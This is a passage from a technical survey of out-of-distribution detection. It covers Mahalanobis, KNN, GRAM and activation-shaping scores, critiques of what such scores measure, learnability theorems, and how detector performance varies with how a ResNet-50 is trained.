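1. Find the directions in which the training features vary most, called the principal subspace.
2. Measure the length r of the part of a new input's features that lies outside this subspace.
3. Multiply r by a constant α, chosen so that αr is on average as large as the maximum logit on training data.
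4. Add αr to the list of logits as the "virtual logit" of an extra class, and apply the softmax.

A high probability for the extra class marks the input as unfamiliar. Ranking inputs by this probability is equivalent to ranking them by the energy score minus αr. If the principal subspace in the example is the plane of the first two features and α is 4, the two inputs have virtual logits of 2 and 8. Both have an energy score of 4.05, but the extra class gets a probability of 0.11 for the first and 0.98 for the second.

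Descriptions of ViM differ on which residual it uses. Yang, Kim and Bahk say it comes from the directions that have no effect on the logits, while *Beyond the Class Subspace* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2026) defines it by a principal subspace, as above. The difference matters for a network like ViT-B/16, which may have no directions that leave the logits unchanged.

ViM uses the same subspace for all classes, so it cannot detect whether a residual is normal for the predicted class. Adding the virtual logit to the energy score can also make detection worse. In tests by Yang, Kim and Bahk, ViM had a higher AUROC than energy on Swin-B (0.896 versus 0.840) but a lower one on ViT-B/16 (0.774 versus 0.793).

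### Mahalanobis distance

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an input lies from a class mean, relative to how much familiar data varies in that direction. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, turned it into an OOD score:

1. Average the training features of each class c to get its mean, μ_c.
2. Subtract the class mean from each training feature vector and compute a single covariance matrix Σ from all the differences.
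3. For a new input, compute the squared distance (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c) to every class.
4. Take the smallest squared distance and reverse its sign.

Suppose a class has its mean at (0, 0), with a variance of 4 along the first feature, a variance of 0.25 along the second, and no correlation between them. The squared Mahalanobis distance from the mean to a point (z₁, z₂) is then z₁²/4 + z₂²/0.25. The points (2, 0) and (0, 2) are both 2 away from the mean in ordinary distance, but their squared Mahalanobis distances are 1 and 16. The standard deviations are 2 and 0.5, so the first point is one standard deviation from the mean and the second is four.

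The method models each class's features as a Gaussian and assumes that all classes have the same covariance. Under these assumptions, the class probabilities have exactly the form of a softmax over linear logits. Lee and colleagues give this as a reason to expect Gaussian features in a softmax classifier, but many other feature distributions are compatible with the same softmax. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, tested the features for normality and rejected it for every class. A large sample can lead to rejection over harmless deviations, so it is more useful to ask how much the deviations hurt detection.

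The original results also depend heavily on two additions. With a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10 and house numbers as OOD data, the AUROC was 0.899 for confidence and 0.939 for the distance alone. Shifting the input's pixels to raise the score, much as ODIN does, increased the AUROC to 0.983. Combining distances from several layers instead gave 0.984, and using both additions gave 0.991. Lee and colleagues fitted the weights for combining layers on validation samples. Later work mostly uses only the last feature layer.

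### Two corrections to the Mahalanobis distance

The squared Mahalanobis distance is a sum of terms l²/λ, one for each independent direction of variation, where l is the input's deviation in that direction and λ is the variance. Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, examined these terms for a network trained on CIFAR-100 and tested on CIFAR-10 images. The CIFAR-10 images were clearly further away than CIFAR-100 images in the 120 directions with the largest variance. The two sets had similar distances in the remaining directions, whose terms made up so much of the total that they obscured the difference.

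The relative Mahalanobis distance of Ren and colleagues takes the squared distance to the nearest class's Gaussian and subtracts the squared distance to a single Gaussian fitted to the whole training set without labels. A direction that does not separate the classes has about the same variance in both fits, so its contributions to the two distances nearly cancel. The subtraction raised the AUROC from 0.75 to 0.81 for a network trained on CIFAR-100 and tested against CIFAR-10, although classifier confidence already reached 0.80. On a genomics benchmark, it raised the AUROC from 0.53 to 0.69. But on a pre-trained ViT fine-tuned on CIFAR-100, the plain distance did slightly better (0.944 compared with 0.931). Ren and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning had already removed most of the uninformative directions.

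The length of the feature vector causes a different problem. In high dimensions, Gaussian feature vectors from one class should all have nearly the same length. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) found that in some networks the lengths vary widely, both within and between classes. In SwinV2-B, a transformer with 87% accuracy on ImageNet, short feature vectors got small distances whether the input was familiar or not. Shortening the feature vectors of OOD inputs made detection worse. The score can accept black or single-colour images for the same reason, since they often produce small activations.

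They correct this by dividing every feature vector by its length before computing the means and covariance, and they do the same to new inputs. Across 44 ImageNet models, this cut the average FPR95 from 42.5% to 34.9% and improved results for all but three models. Two of the exceptions were vision transformers whose feature lengths were already close to what the Gaussian model predicts.

The covariance matrix is hard to estimate even with either correction. With 2,048 features, it has about 2.1 million distinct entries. The score also divides by the variances, so errors in the smallest ones matter most. In the two-dimensional example, estimating the second variance as 0.01 instead of 0.25 would change the squared distance of (0, 2) from 16 to 400. If a variance is zero, the matrix has no inverse. *Igeood* (2022) notes that this is common and uses a pseudo-inverse, which ignores directions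 with zero variance, so an input that is unusual only in one of those directions gets no penalty. Adding a small constant to every variance avoids both problems but requires choosing the constant.

### Distance to the nearest neighbours

The k-nearest-neighbour score (KNN) avoids the covariance matrix by comparing each input directly with the training data. Sun and colleagues divide every training feature vector by its length and store the results. They do the same to a new input's feature vector, and the score is the negative of its distance to the k-th closest stored vector. The vectors (3, 4) and (6, 8) both become (0.6, 0.8), so only a feature vector's direction affects the score. With k = 1, a single odd training image could make an unfamiliar input look familiar, so k is usually larger. Sun and colleagues chose 50 for CIFAR-10 and 200 for CIFAR-100 from ten candidates between 1 and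 5,000.

On a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and tested with five OOD datasets, KNN had an average FPR95 of 29%, compared with 38% for both energy and the Mahalanobis distance. Mahalanobis did better than KNN on house numbers, with an FPR95 of 9% compared with 28%, but much worse on photographs of scenes, with 84% compared with 48%.

Some of KNN's advantage may come from normalising the features, which the standard Mahalanobis score does not do. When Müller and Hein normalised the features for both methods, Mahalanobis had a lower FPR95 than KNN on all 44 ImageNet models. But normalisation doesn't explain all of the advantage. Sun and colleagues compared KNN with a Mahalanobis method that also normalises its features, using a CIFAR-10 network trained with a contrastive loss, which pulls images of the same class together in feature space. KNN had an FPR95 of 11%, compared with 17% for the Mahalanobis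 method.

KNN's characteristic weakness is hubness, in which a few training points in a high-dimensional space can become near neighbours of a very large number of inputs. Unfamiliar inputs among them then look closer to the training data than they should. Yang, Kim and Bahk attribute KNN's AUROC of 0.448 on ViT-B/16 to hubness, but they did not measure it directly. That result used only 1% of the training images, and the AUROC was 0.778 with all of them. The choice of k could also explain the low score, because with about 13 stored images per class, the 50th neighbour of a familiar image must belong to another class.

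### Statistics from several layers: GRAM

All the scores so far can be computed from the last feature layer alone. Earlier layers contain information that the last one may have lost, and Lee and colleagues found that distances computed in those layers often separated OOD images better than distances in the final features. GRAM, which Sastry and Oore introduced in 2020, checks whether the activations in many layers occur in their usual combinations.

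Each layer of a convolutional network produces many channels, and each channel is a map of activations over the image. GRAM multiplies the activations of two channels at every position and adds up the products. The sum is large if both channels tend to be active in the same places. The table of these sums for all pairs of channels is a Gram matrix, which gives the method its name. GRAM also computes Gram matrices with the activations raised to higher powers.

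For each class, GRAM records the smallest and largest value that each Gram matrix entry takes across the training data. It then measures how far a new input's entries fall outside the ranges for its predicted class. If a range runs from 2 to 10, a value of 8 adds nothing and a value of 15 adds (15 − 10)/10, or 0.5. GRAM totals these deviations within each layer, divides each total by the layer's typical total on held-out familiar data, sums the results across layers, and reverses the sign.

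The ranges can take up a lot of memory. A layer with 256 channels has 32,896 pairs, counting each channel paired with itself. Storing two limits per pair for 1,000 classes takes about 66 million numbers for that layer, and higher powers add more. One unusual training image can also widen the ranges and let similar unfamiliar inputs go undetected. Because GRAM adds up activations over the whole image, it may miss a new class that has the same textures as a familiar one.

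### Changing the features before computing energy

ReAct, ASH and SCALE use activation shaping, which means they modify the features, pass them through the last layer, and compute the energy score from the new logits. ReAct caps every activation at a threshold taken from familiar data. ASH sets an input's smaller activations to zero and, in a common version, multiplies the rest by exp(s/t), where s is the sum of the activations before the removal and t is the sum after it. SCALE multiplies all the activations by the same kind of factor without removing any, although Yang, Kim and Bahk describe it as removing some too.

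Suppose a single class has a weight of 1 on each of four features, so the logit and the energy score both equal the sum of the activations. A familiar input has activations (2.5, 2.1, 1.9, 1.5), and an unfamiliar one has (9, 0, 0, 0). ReAct caps activations at 3, and the other two methods compute t from the larger half of the activations.

| Method | Familiar input | Unfamiliar input |
|---|---|---|
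| Plain energy | 8.0 | 9.0 |
| ReAct | 8.0 | 3.0 |
| ASH | 26.2 | 24.5 |
| SCALE | 45.5 | 24.5 |

The plain energy score ranks the unfamiliar input as more familiar than the familiar one because the unfamiliar input has a single large activation. ReAct removes most of that activation. ASH and SCALE give the familiar input a larger scaling factor because its activations are spread more evenly.

All three methods depend on unfamiliar inputs producing a few large activations and little else. Yang, Kim and Bahk found such spikes in a convolutional network, but in a ViT the activations were spread symmetrically around zero, with no clear difference between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Removing the lowest activations in a ViT deletes the large negative ones, which may matter as much as the positive ones. The AUROC of ASH fell from 0.837 on ResNet-50 to 0.368 on ViT-B/16, and that of SCALE fell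 from 0.867 to 0.710. ReAct's fell much less, from 0.862 to 0.818.

ASH did just as badly in a wider test, with an average FPR95 of 90.7% over Müller and Hein's 44 models, barely better than the 95% expected of a random score. But on one of those models, a ResNet-50 with contrastive training, it had the lowest FPR95 of all the methods, at 40.6%. Training can matter even when the architecture is fixed. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, tested 56 ResNet-50 models and found that ReAct and SCALE did markedly worse on the most accurate ones, while GRAM hardly changed.

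### Storage and running time

Yang, Kim and Bahk compared how long most of these scores take to compute for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, using one A6000 graphics card. The times cover only the scoring, after the network has produced its features.

| Score | Kept from training | Storage | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | nothing | none | under 0.001 ms |
| ReAct, ASH, SCALE | a threshold or percentile | under 0.1 MB | under 0.001 ms |
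| CORE | one direction per class, scaling constants | 8 MB | under 0.001 ms |
| ViM | subspace and α | 8 MB | about 0.01 ms |
| Mahalanobis | class means, inverse covariance | 32 MB | about 0.01 ms |
| KNN | training features | 105 MB | 0.34 ms |

The KNN figures are for 1% of the training images. Storing features for all of ImageNet takes about 10 GB, and the time for an exact search grows in proportion to the number of stored vectors. Approximate search is faster, and Sun and colleagues cite software that searches billions of images in milliseconds.

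### Features that lose the difference

A feature score can detect an unfamiliar input only if the network gives it unusual features. Yang, Kar and colleagues argue that networks often fail to do this when all the training images come from one kind of source, such as tissue slides or satellite photographs. What the images have in common doesn't help to tell the classes apart, so training does little to make the network represent it. On six of their eight datasets, 64 of a ResNet-50's 2,048 feature directions held more than 88% of the variance. An image from a completely different source can then have features similar to those of the training images, and Mahalanobis, KNN and ViM all have trouble detecting it.

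Yang, Kar and colleagues changed the training rather than the score. They trained each network to classify images and also to reproduce some of the information in DINOv2, a network pre-trained on varied images. On ResNet-50, this lowered the average FPR95 on images from other sources by 11 to 13 percentage points for Mahalanobis, KNN and ViM. Scores computed from DINOv2's own features had an FPR95 of 1% on those images, but 81% on new classes from the same source as the training data.

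## Errors that a better scoring rule cannot remove

Yang, Kar and colleagues found that networks trained on a single kind of image often give unfamiliar images features typical of their training images. Li and colleagues argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that every classifier trained only on in-distribution data has some version of this problem.

In a position paper at ICML 2025, Li and colleagues argue that some errors will remain whichever score one picks, because none of the scores measures the probability that an input came from a different distribution. Confidence and the other output scores reflect how unsure the model is about which known label fits, while feature scores reflect how unusual the input's features are. These scores can therefore flag ID inputs that are ambiguous or unusual and miss OOD inputs that are neither. Most of the paper's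 experiments try to show that these errors are large in practice.

### Unfamiliar inputs with familiar features

In the simplest test, Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on the aeroplane, cat and truck classes of CIFAR-10, where it reached 95% accuracy, and then gave it pictures of dogs. The network hadn't learned what distinguishes a cat from a dog, because it didn't need to in order to tell cats from aeroplanes and trucks. The dogs' features almost entirely overlapped the cats', and the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.537, barely above chance.

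A network can learn to separate three classes without learning much else, so a second test used four networks trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, two ResNets and two vision transformers. For each network, Li and colleagues trained an "oracle", a linear classifier that learns to separate ID features from OOD features using labelled examples of both, and measured its AUROC on held-out examples. A real detector never has such labels, so the oracle's AUROC should show roughly how well the features can separate the two groups. The OOD images came from Textures, iNaturalist's species photographs, and ImageNet-OOD, a set of ImageNet-21K images whose content doesn't overlap with the 1,000 training classes. On the harder sets, even the oracle could not separate ID from OOD images cleanly.

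Li and colleagues call one minus the oracle's AUROC the irreducible error. That term is a little too strong, because the oracle is a linear classifier with a flat boundary, while Mahalanobis and KNN have curved ones. If familiar features filled a ball and unfamiliar ones surrounded it on all sides, a linear classifier would do no better than chance, but distance from the centre would separate them perfectly. The oracle also uses only the last feature layer, so its error doesn't limit scores such as GRAM that use earlier layers. Still, if two inputs have identical final features, any score computed from those features or from the classifier's outputs will be the same for both.

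### Useful directions that nobody can identify in advance

Features can contain the difference between familiar and unfamiliar inputs even when that difference is hard to detect. Suppose a network has 768 features, all independent and with variance 1 on familiar data. Unfamiliar inputs differ only in the first feature, where their average is 3 instead of 0. The squared Mahalanobis distance is a sum of 768 squared values. The shift adds about 9 to this sum on average, but the sum already has a standard deviation of about 39 on familiar inputs.

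| Features in the distance | AUROC |
|---|---|
| the first only | 0.97 |
| 32, including the first | 0.76 |
| all 768 | 0.56 |

Li and colleagues measured this loss on the same four ImageNet networks. They computed the principal components of the ID and OOD features, kept the first 32, 64, 128 or 256, whichever gave the best AUROC, and recomputed the Mahalanobis distance. The AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. For the two transformers, this closed nearly all of the gap between the Mahalanobis distance and the oracle. Picking the best of four settings on the test data slightly inflates the result, but the experiment is meant to show what someone who already had the OOD data could achieve.

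The useful directions also depend on the OOD data. With the smaller transformer, ViT-S/16, the 32 components chosen for ImageNet-OOD improved detection on that dataset but worsened it on Textures and iNaturalist. The relative Mahalanobis distance and ViM are both designed to discount unhelpful directions using ID data alone. On ImageNet-OOD they helped the transformers little and sometimes did worse than the plain distance.

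Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, reports a similar gap and connects it to the argument of Li and colleagues. Balachandran switches off random attention heads in a transformer and records how the representation of the input changes, which gives 77 numbers per input. Across 19 settings, a linear classifier trained on these numbers with OOD labels reached AUROCs from 0.87 to 1.00, and no detector fitted to ID data alone matched it. In the hardest case, a newsgroup about Macintosh hardware that the model had never seen, the linear classifier had an AUROC of 0.88 and the detectors between 0.51 and 0.60. The study is a single-author preprint, but it covers text and documents as well as photographs.

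A good combination of an output score and a feature score can recover some of the loss, since the two may fail on different inputs. CORE, for example, beat both of its components. Li and colleagues added the normalised Mahalanobis distance to the normalised confidence and found gains on Textures for some models, but no clear advantage on iNaturalist or ImageNet-OOD. Even a good combination can't help with inputs like the dogs, for which both scores look normal.

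### Doubt about the label

Li and colleagues distinguish label uncertainty, which is doubt about which known label is correct, from OOD uncertainty, which is doubt about whether the input is ID at all. Output scores measure label uncertainty, so using them to detect OOD inputs confuses the two.

Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, such as a desk with a keyboard and a mug on it. These images are in-distribution, but a classifier should be uncertain about them because several labels fit. Li and colleagues identified them using human annotations and found that average uncertainty was much higher for them than for other in-distribution images. The output scores had AUROCs of about 0.6 for separating just these images from ImageNet-OOD.

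The opposite error occurs when a classifier is confident about an unfamiliar input. All the output scores performed close to chance on the class of striped surfaces in the Textures dataset, and a ResNet-50 was often highly confident about these images. In a smaller experiment, a network trained to tell cars from trucks labelled dogs as trucks, with confidences that overlapped entirely with those for real trucks.

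Li and colleagues measured how common such errors are by computing FPR95 for 14 ImageNet models on the three OOD sets. FPR95 is the percentage of OOD images a detector accepts when it accepts 95% of ID images. It averaged 66.5% for confidence and was also above 60% on average for entropy, maximum logit and energy. A random score would accept 95% of OOD images, so these scores are informative, but a detector using them at this threshold would still accept most OOD images.

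The results on text were worse. Li and colleagues used a BART language model trained on Multi-NLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The model had 96.3% accuracy on this data. On SNLI, which has sentence pairs based on image captions, FPR95 was between 95% and 96% for all four scores, no better than random. On QNLI, which pairs questions with sentences from Wikipedia, it was between 83% and 88%. The SNLI result is less alarming than it looks because SNLI uses the same three labels as Multi-NLI. Accepting its pairs is a mistake only if the detector is supposed to flag covariate shift, and BART may label many of them correctly.

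### Doubt that shrinks as data grows

One common response is that the detector should use a better kind of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from ambiguity in the data, and more training examples won't remove it. Epistemic uncertainty is doubt about which model is right, given limited data. Averaging over many plausible models, for instance an ensemble of networks trained separately, makes it possible to tell the two apart:

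entropy of the average prediction = average entropy of the predictions + disagreement between the models

The disagreement term is the mutual information between the label and the model's parameters. Suppose two models each assign probabilities of (0.5, 0.5) to an input. Their average prediction has an entropy of 0.69, all of it aleatoric. If one model instead assigns (1, 0) and the other (0, 1), the average prediction and its entropy stay the same, but all of the uncertainty is epistemic. It seems natural to expect the second pattern on unfamiliar inputs, since nothing in the training data forces the models to agree there.

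Li and colleagues object that epistemic uncertainty shrinks as ID data accumulates, whereas the OOD inputs stay just as foreign. A linear model with one uncertain weight shows how this happens. Let the weight have a prior variance of 1 and the noise a variance of 1. On familiar data, let the feature it multiplies have mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.1. After n examples, the variance of the weight is about 1 / (1 + 0.01n). An input with a feature value of 3 is 30 standard deviations from the training average, and the model's epistemic variance on it is 9 times the variance of the weight:

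| Training examples | Variance of the weight | Epistemic variance on the unfamiliar input |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 9 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.09 |

With 10,000 examples, the model is almost certain of its prediction on an input unlike anything it has seen.

Li and colleagues observed this effect when they fitted a Bayesian linear layer to features from an ImageNet ResNet-18 to classify aeroplanes, dogs and trucks. As they added training data, the range of plausible layers narrowed and detection got worse, approaching the performance of a single ordinary classifier.

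The argument assumes that the data determine the relevant parameters. In the linear example, if the feature were exactly zero on all familiar data, the weight would keep its prior variance of 1 no matter how many examples were added, and the unfamiliar input would keep its epistemic variance of 9. Large networks have many parameters that the training data barely constrain, so ensemble members may keep disagreeing far from the data for a long time as examples are added. But how much they disagree then depends on the prior and the training procedure, neither of which contains information about which inputs are OOD.

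### Why density doesn't settle the matter

A detector can also drop the classifier and use a generative model to estimate p_in(x), the density of familiar inputs around x, then reject inputs with low density. But by Bayes' rule, ranking inputs by their probability of being OOD means ranking them by the ratio p_out(x) / p_in(x), where p_out(x) is the density of OOD inputs, and the generative model estimates only the denominator.

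Li and colleagues illustrate the difference with ID and OOD data from normal distributions with variance 1 and means 0 and 2, respectively. The ratio p_in / p_out equals exp(2 − 2x), so the best possible score ranks lower values of x as more likely to be ID. The AUROC of this score is the probability that a random ID value is below a random OOD value. The OOD value minus the ID value is normally distributed with mean 2 and variance 2, so this probability is 0.921.

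The true ID density instead ranks inputs by how close they are to 0. It orders a pair correctly when the OOD value is further from 0 than the ID value, which happens when their difference and sum have the same sign. The two signs are independent here, and each is positive with probability 0.921, so the AUROC is 0.921² + 0.079², or 0.855. This is lower than the AUROC of a rule under which x = −50 would count as extremely familiar, even though the density is a perfect model of the ID data.

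That rule works only because the OOD data happens to lie on the right. The table shows what happens if it lies elsewhere.

| OOD data | AUROC of true ID density | AUROC of ranking by low x |
|---|---|---|
| N(2,1) | 0.855 | 0.921 |
| N(−2,1) | 0.855 | 0.079 |
| half from each | 0.855 | 0.500 |

In the last row, the ratio p_out / p_in grows steadily with distance from 0, so density gives the best possible ranking. More generally, density is the right score if OOD inputs are spread evenly over the input space. Using it means guessing how OOD inputs are distributed, and in one dimension the guess is fairly sensible.

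For images the guess is much harder to defend, because "evenly" depends on how the inputs are represented. *Perfect density models cannot guarantee anomaly detection* (2020) shows this with the change-of-variables formula. Suppose x lies between 0 and 1 and has density 2x, so that 0.9 looks more familiar than 0.1. If the same inputs are recorded as v = x⁴, the density of v is 1 / (2√v), which falls as v rises, so the input that was 0.1 now looks more familiar than the one that was 0.9. The likelihood ratio avoids this problem, because the change of scale multiplies p_in and p_out by the same factor, which cancels.

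Some researchers replace density with typicality and check whether an input lies where most of the probability is. In a standard normal distribution with d dimensions, the point of highest density is the origin, but nearly all samples lie at a distance of about √d from it. The origin is therefore highly atypical in its distance. But Li and colleagues note that its coordinates average 0, which is the expected average for a sample. So typicality requires choosing which property to check, and the right choice again depends on what the OOD inputs look like.

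Density can also reflect details that are irrelevant to detection. Li and colleagues imagine a dataset with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If dogs and cats are equally common overall, a model of breed frequencies correctly gives each dog breed 1/100 the probability of each cat breed, but this difference doesn't help detect a horse as out-of-distribution.

Experiments with real models are consistent with this. Li and colleagues fitted the Gaussian model behind the Mahalanobis distance to ResNet-50 features, then gradually replaced its covariance matrix with the identity matrix. The model fitted ID data worse and worse, but its AUROC on ImageNet-OOD rose at every step. This is probably because, as Balachandran explains, dividing by the variances shrinks differences in high-variance directions, which can be the ones that separate OOD inputs. When RealNVP models, a type of generative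 model, were trained on photographs of faces, their AUROC for detecting CIFAR-10 images eventually fell as they got better at modelling faces. A diffusion model trained on ImageNet did reasonably well on iNaturalist but failed badly on Textures, where it often reconstructed noisy texture images accurately although it had never trained on them.

### Using a likelihood ratio

If the right score is a ratio, one can try to estimate it. Zhang and Wischik (2022), in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, argue that likelihood ratios are the principled method, not a patch for density models. Their framework treats the methods as comparing the training data with a second dataset that serves as a proxy for OOD data, and the important differences between methods are in how they construct that second dataset.

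*OOD Detection with immature Models* (2025) describes an early method, published by Ren and others in 2019, that divides an input's likelihood under the main model by its likelihood under a background model. It does this so that the background statistics cancel and the score depends more on what the image contains.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection with Class Ratio Estimation* (2022) estimates the ratio with a binary classifier, so no generative model is needed. If the classifier is trained on equal numbers of ID and proxy inputs and gives an input a probability c of being ID, its estimate of p_in / p_out is c / (1 − c). A probability of 0.9 therefore corresponds to a ratio of 9. The oracle of Li and colleagues is the same kind of classifier, trained on the real OOD data instead of a proxy.

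How well a likelihood ratio works depends on how closely its proxy matches the OOD data. In the one-dimensional example, using N(−2,1) as the proxy when the OOD data came from N(2,1) would rank high values as most familiar and give an AUROC of 0.079, far worse than plain density. Outlier exposure and an extra "other" class depend similarly on the supplied outliers. The likelihood ratio is the right target, but the builder still has to make an assumption about the OOD data, and a bad assumption can give worse results than making none.

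### What can be learned from familiar data alone

The experiments above concern particular scores and networks, but learning theory can address whether any method could succeed. *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) considers a set of possible situations, each consisting of an ID distribution and an OOD distribution. It calls detection learnable if a single algorithm, trained only on ID samples, achieves a risk arbitrarily close to that of the best available rule in every situation in the set as its sample grows. This risk counts both mislabelled ID inputs and accepted OOD inputs.

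"Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?" (Fang et al., 2022) proves that, except for trivial classes of rules, detection isn't learnable if the detector must handle every possible situation, because ID and OOD inputs can overlap. Suppose 20% of ID inputs and 20% of OOD inputs fall in a region where nothing tells them apart, and a share α of test inputs is OOD. Accepting that region adds 0.2α to the error rate, and rejecting it adds 0.2(1 − α). Rejecting is better if α is above one half and worse if it is below, but the ID training data contains no information about α.

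Ruling out overlap isn't enough. A second theorem shows that detection remains unlearnable over all non-overlapping situations under three conditions:

1. The class of rules has a finite VC dimension, a standard measure of how flexible the class is. Neural networks of a fixed size generally meet this condition.
2. For every input, some rule in the class rejects it.
3. There is no finite limit on how many distinct inputs a rule can accept.

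Finite VC dimension normally guarantees that ordinary classification is learnable, so here detection is strictly harder than classification. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves similar impossibility results for AUROC, so the difficulty doesn't come from having to set a threshold.

Detection is still learnable in some settings. For detectors based on fully connected networks, it is learnable over all non-overlapping situations if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but a 32 × 32 colour image has about 10^7398 possible values, so the result is of little practical help. If there are only finitely many possible ID distributions and the inputs are bounded, detection is learnable exactly when one rule can be nearly optimal on the ID data and on every OOD distribution that might accompany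 it. Fang and colleagues also conclude that far-OOD detection is learnable for images, but that we shouldn't expect one algorithm to work everywhere.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, relax the definition. In uniform learnability, a sample size fixed in advance is enough for every situation in the set. In non-uniform learnability, the algorithm still stops with a good detector every time, but the number of samples it needs can vary without limit from one situation to another. They find that the relaxed version is often achievable where the stricter one isn't:

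| Assumption about the ID and OOD data | Non-uniformly learnable? | Uniformly learnable? |
|---|---|---|
| No overlap | no | no |
| Separated by more than a known distance τ | yes | if the ID region has a known maximum size |
| No overlap, and one of the two densities varies smoothly | yes | if the ID region has a known maximum size |
| No overlap, and the ID region is convex | not in two or more dimensions | not in two or more dimensions |
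| No overlap, convex ID region, and ID data has a density | yes | not in two or more dimensions |

The result in the first row is stronger than the earlier theorem because it holds without any limit on the class of rules. Garov and Chaudhuri prove it with rules that each accept every number between 0 and 1 except one, which no finite sample of accepted numbers can reveal. They present this as a disproof of Fang and colleagues' conjecture that detection is learnable whenever a class simple enough for ordinary classification contains a perfect rule.

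The algorithm for the second row accepts any input within τ of a training input. This is close to the KNN score with k = 1 and a threshold of τ, so the theorem gives some support to a method people use. But the builder has to know τ, and the gap has to exist in the space where the distances are computed. There was no such gap between dogs and cats in the three-class network.

These theorems apply to algorithms that must succeed in every situation in a large set, including situations designed to defeat them. Someone building a detector for only a few kinds of unfamiliar input can do much better than the worst case. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that existing detectors may do reasonably well because real data and benchmarks have helpful properties, but they leave identifying those properties to future work.

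### How much the objections leave standing

Broad pretraining helps, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. On ImageNet-OOD, the FPR95 of confidence was 83% for a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet and 56% for ViT-G/14 DINOv2, a very large transformer pretrained on internet-scale data. For the maximum logit, the figures were 85% and 45%. A network trained on more kinds of things has more features for telling a new class from an old one. But even for ViT-G/14, the oracle's AUROC was more than 5 percentage points below perfect, and that of the best of six ordinary scores was lower.

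Some of the gain from pretraining also comes from having already seen the supposedly unfamiliar classes. Across 54 models, the AUROC of confidence rose almost in line with ImageNet accuracy up to about 75% accuracy, then varied more. On ImageNet-OOD, it jumped for models pretrained on ImageNet-21K, the collection from which the ImageNet-OOD images come. This makes the benchmark result misleading as evidence about novelty, but pretraining on the kinds of input that will turn up later is still worthwhile when possible.

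Detectors can also do well on classes that a network has never seen. Balachandran trained document classifiers with one type of document left out of the training data, then used that type as OOD. The Mahalanobis distance had AUROCs of 0.94 for memos, 0.91 for forms, 0.88 for résumés and 0.86 for scientific papers. In an earlier version of the memo test, the attention-head detector scored 0.326, far below chance, because the training data included memos. After Balachandran removed them and retrained the classifier, the same detector reached 0.911. A very poor result can therefore come from a problem with the data rather than a fundamental limit.

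Li and colleagues also question whether detectors should flag every shift. Designers build networks and choose training augmentations so that predictions stay the same when an image is shifted or slightly altered. The better this works, the less the predictions reveal about covariate shift. For noisy images or scans from a new hospital, a classifier that still gives the right answer may be more useful than a detector that rejects the input.

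The objection to output scores is much weaker when the aim is to catch the classifier's own mistakes. The score then needs to measure doubt about the label, and it is reasonable to send a photograph with two plausible labels to a human. *When Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026) found that, for classifiers trained on partly mislabelled data, low-confidence mistakes on ID inputs had energy scores in the same range as OOD inputs, while correctly classified ID inputs stayed better separated. A detector of new classes can't distinguish these mistakes from OOD inputs, but a system that only needs to withhold wrong answers can reject both. It would still accept inputs that the network mislabels with high confidence, such as a dog labelled as a truck.

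## Choosing a score for a given model

Published rankings of OOD scores mostly come from tests on a few networks trained in the standard way, and they often don't hold for the particular model someone has to protect.

### One architecture, 56 ways of training it

Krumpl and colleagues varied only the training method across 56 ResNet-50 networks, all trained on ImageNet and none tuned for OOD detection. One network used the original training method, while others used adversarial training (on images altered to fool the network), heavier augmentation, contrastive or self-supervised pretraining, or recent recipes that combine many techniques to raise accuracy.

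They tested 21 post-hoc scores on each network, using eight OOD datasets in four categories: near-OOD, far-OOD, "extreme" and synthetic. The extreme category contained handwritten digits and small greyscale pictures of clothes, and the synthetic category imitated problems such as sensor failures.

They then used an analysis of variance to divide the variation in AUROC among the possible causes:

| Source of variation | Share |
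|---|---|
| OOD category | 34% |
| Pairing of model and score | 21% |
| Model alone | 10% |
| Pairing of all three | 9% |
| Score alone | 7% |
| Pairing of score and category | 5% |
| Pairing of model and category | 3% |
| Unexplained | 11% |

The second row shows how much of the variation depends on the pairing of score and model. Suppose score A has an AUROC of 0.9 on model 1 and 0.7 on model 2, and score B has the reverse. Both scores average 0.8, and so do both models, so predicting the AUROC requires knowing both the score and the model. In the real data, the pairing explained three times as much variation as the choice of score alone. When Krumpl and colleagues left out the near-OOD sets, on which most scores perform poorly, its share rose to about a third.

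SCALE had the best average rank across the 56 networks, at 5.15 out of 21, and GRAM averaged 6.54. But SCALE's results varied a lot between networks. SCALE, ASH and ReAct all had their best or nearly their best results on the original ResNet-50, the network researchers usually use to develop such methods. GRAM's AUROC was on average only 1.7 percentage points below its value on that network. The difference was 2.2 points for fDBD, which measures how far an input's features lie from the boundaries between classes.

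Because Krumpl and colleagues retuned the adjustable scores for every network, outdated settings alone don't explain the failures. Their validation data included OOD samples, so a builder without such samples should expect somewhat worse results.

### Does a more accurate classifier detect better?

Averaged over all the scores, AUROC rose with accuracy up to 76.19%, the original network's accuracy (rank correlation 0.38), and declined slightly beyond it (−0.08). Over the whole range, the rank correlation was 0.04.

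The individual networks show how little the "slight decline" tells you about any one of them:

| Training | ImageNet accuracy | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, one of the strongest settings | 54.6% | 0.706 |
| Adversarial, very weak | 75.7% | 0.885 |
| Supervised contrastive | 77.4% | 0.790 |
| AugMix augmentation | 77.6% | 0.897 |
| CutMix augmentation | 78.6% | 0.797 |
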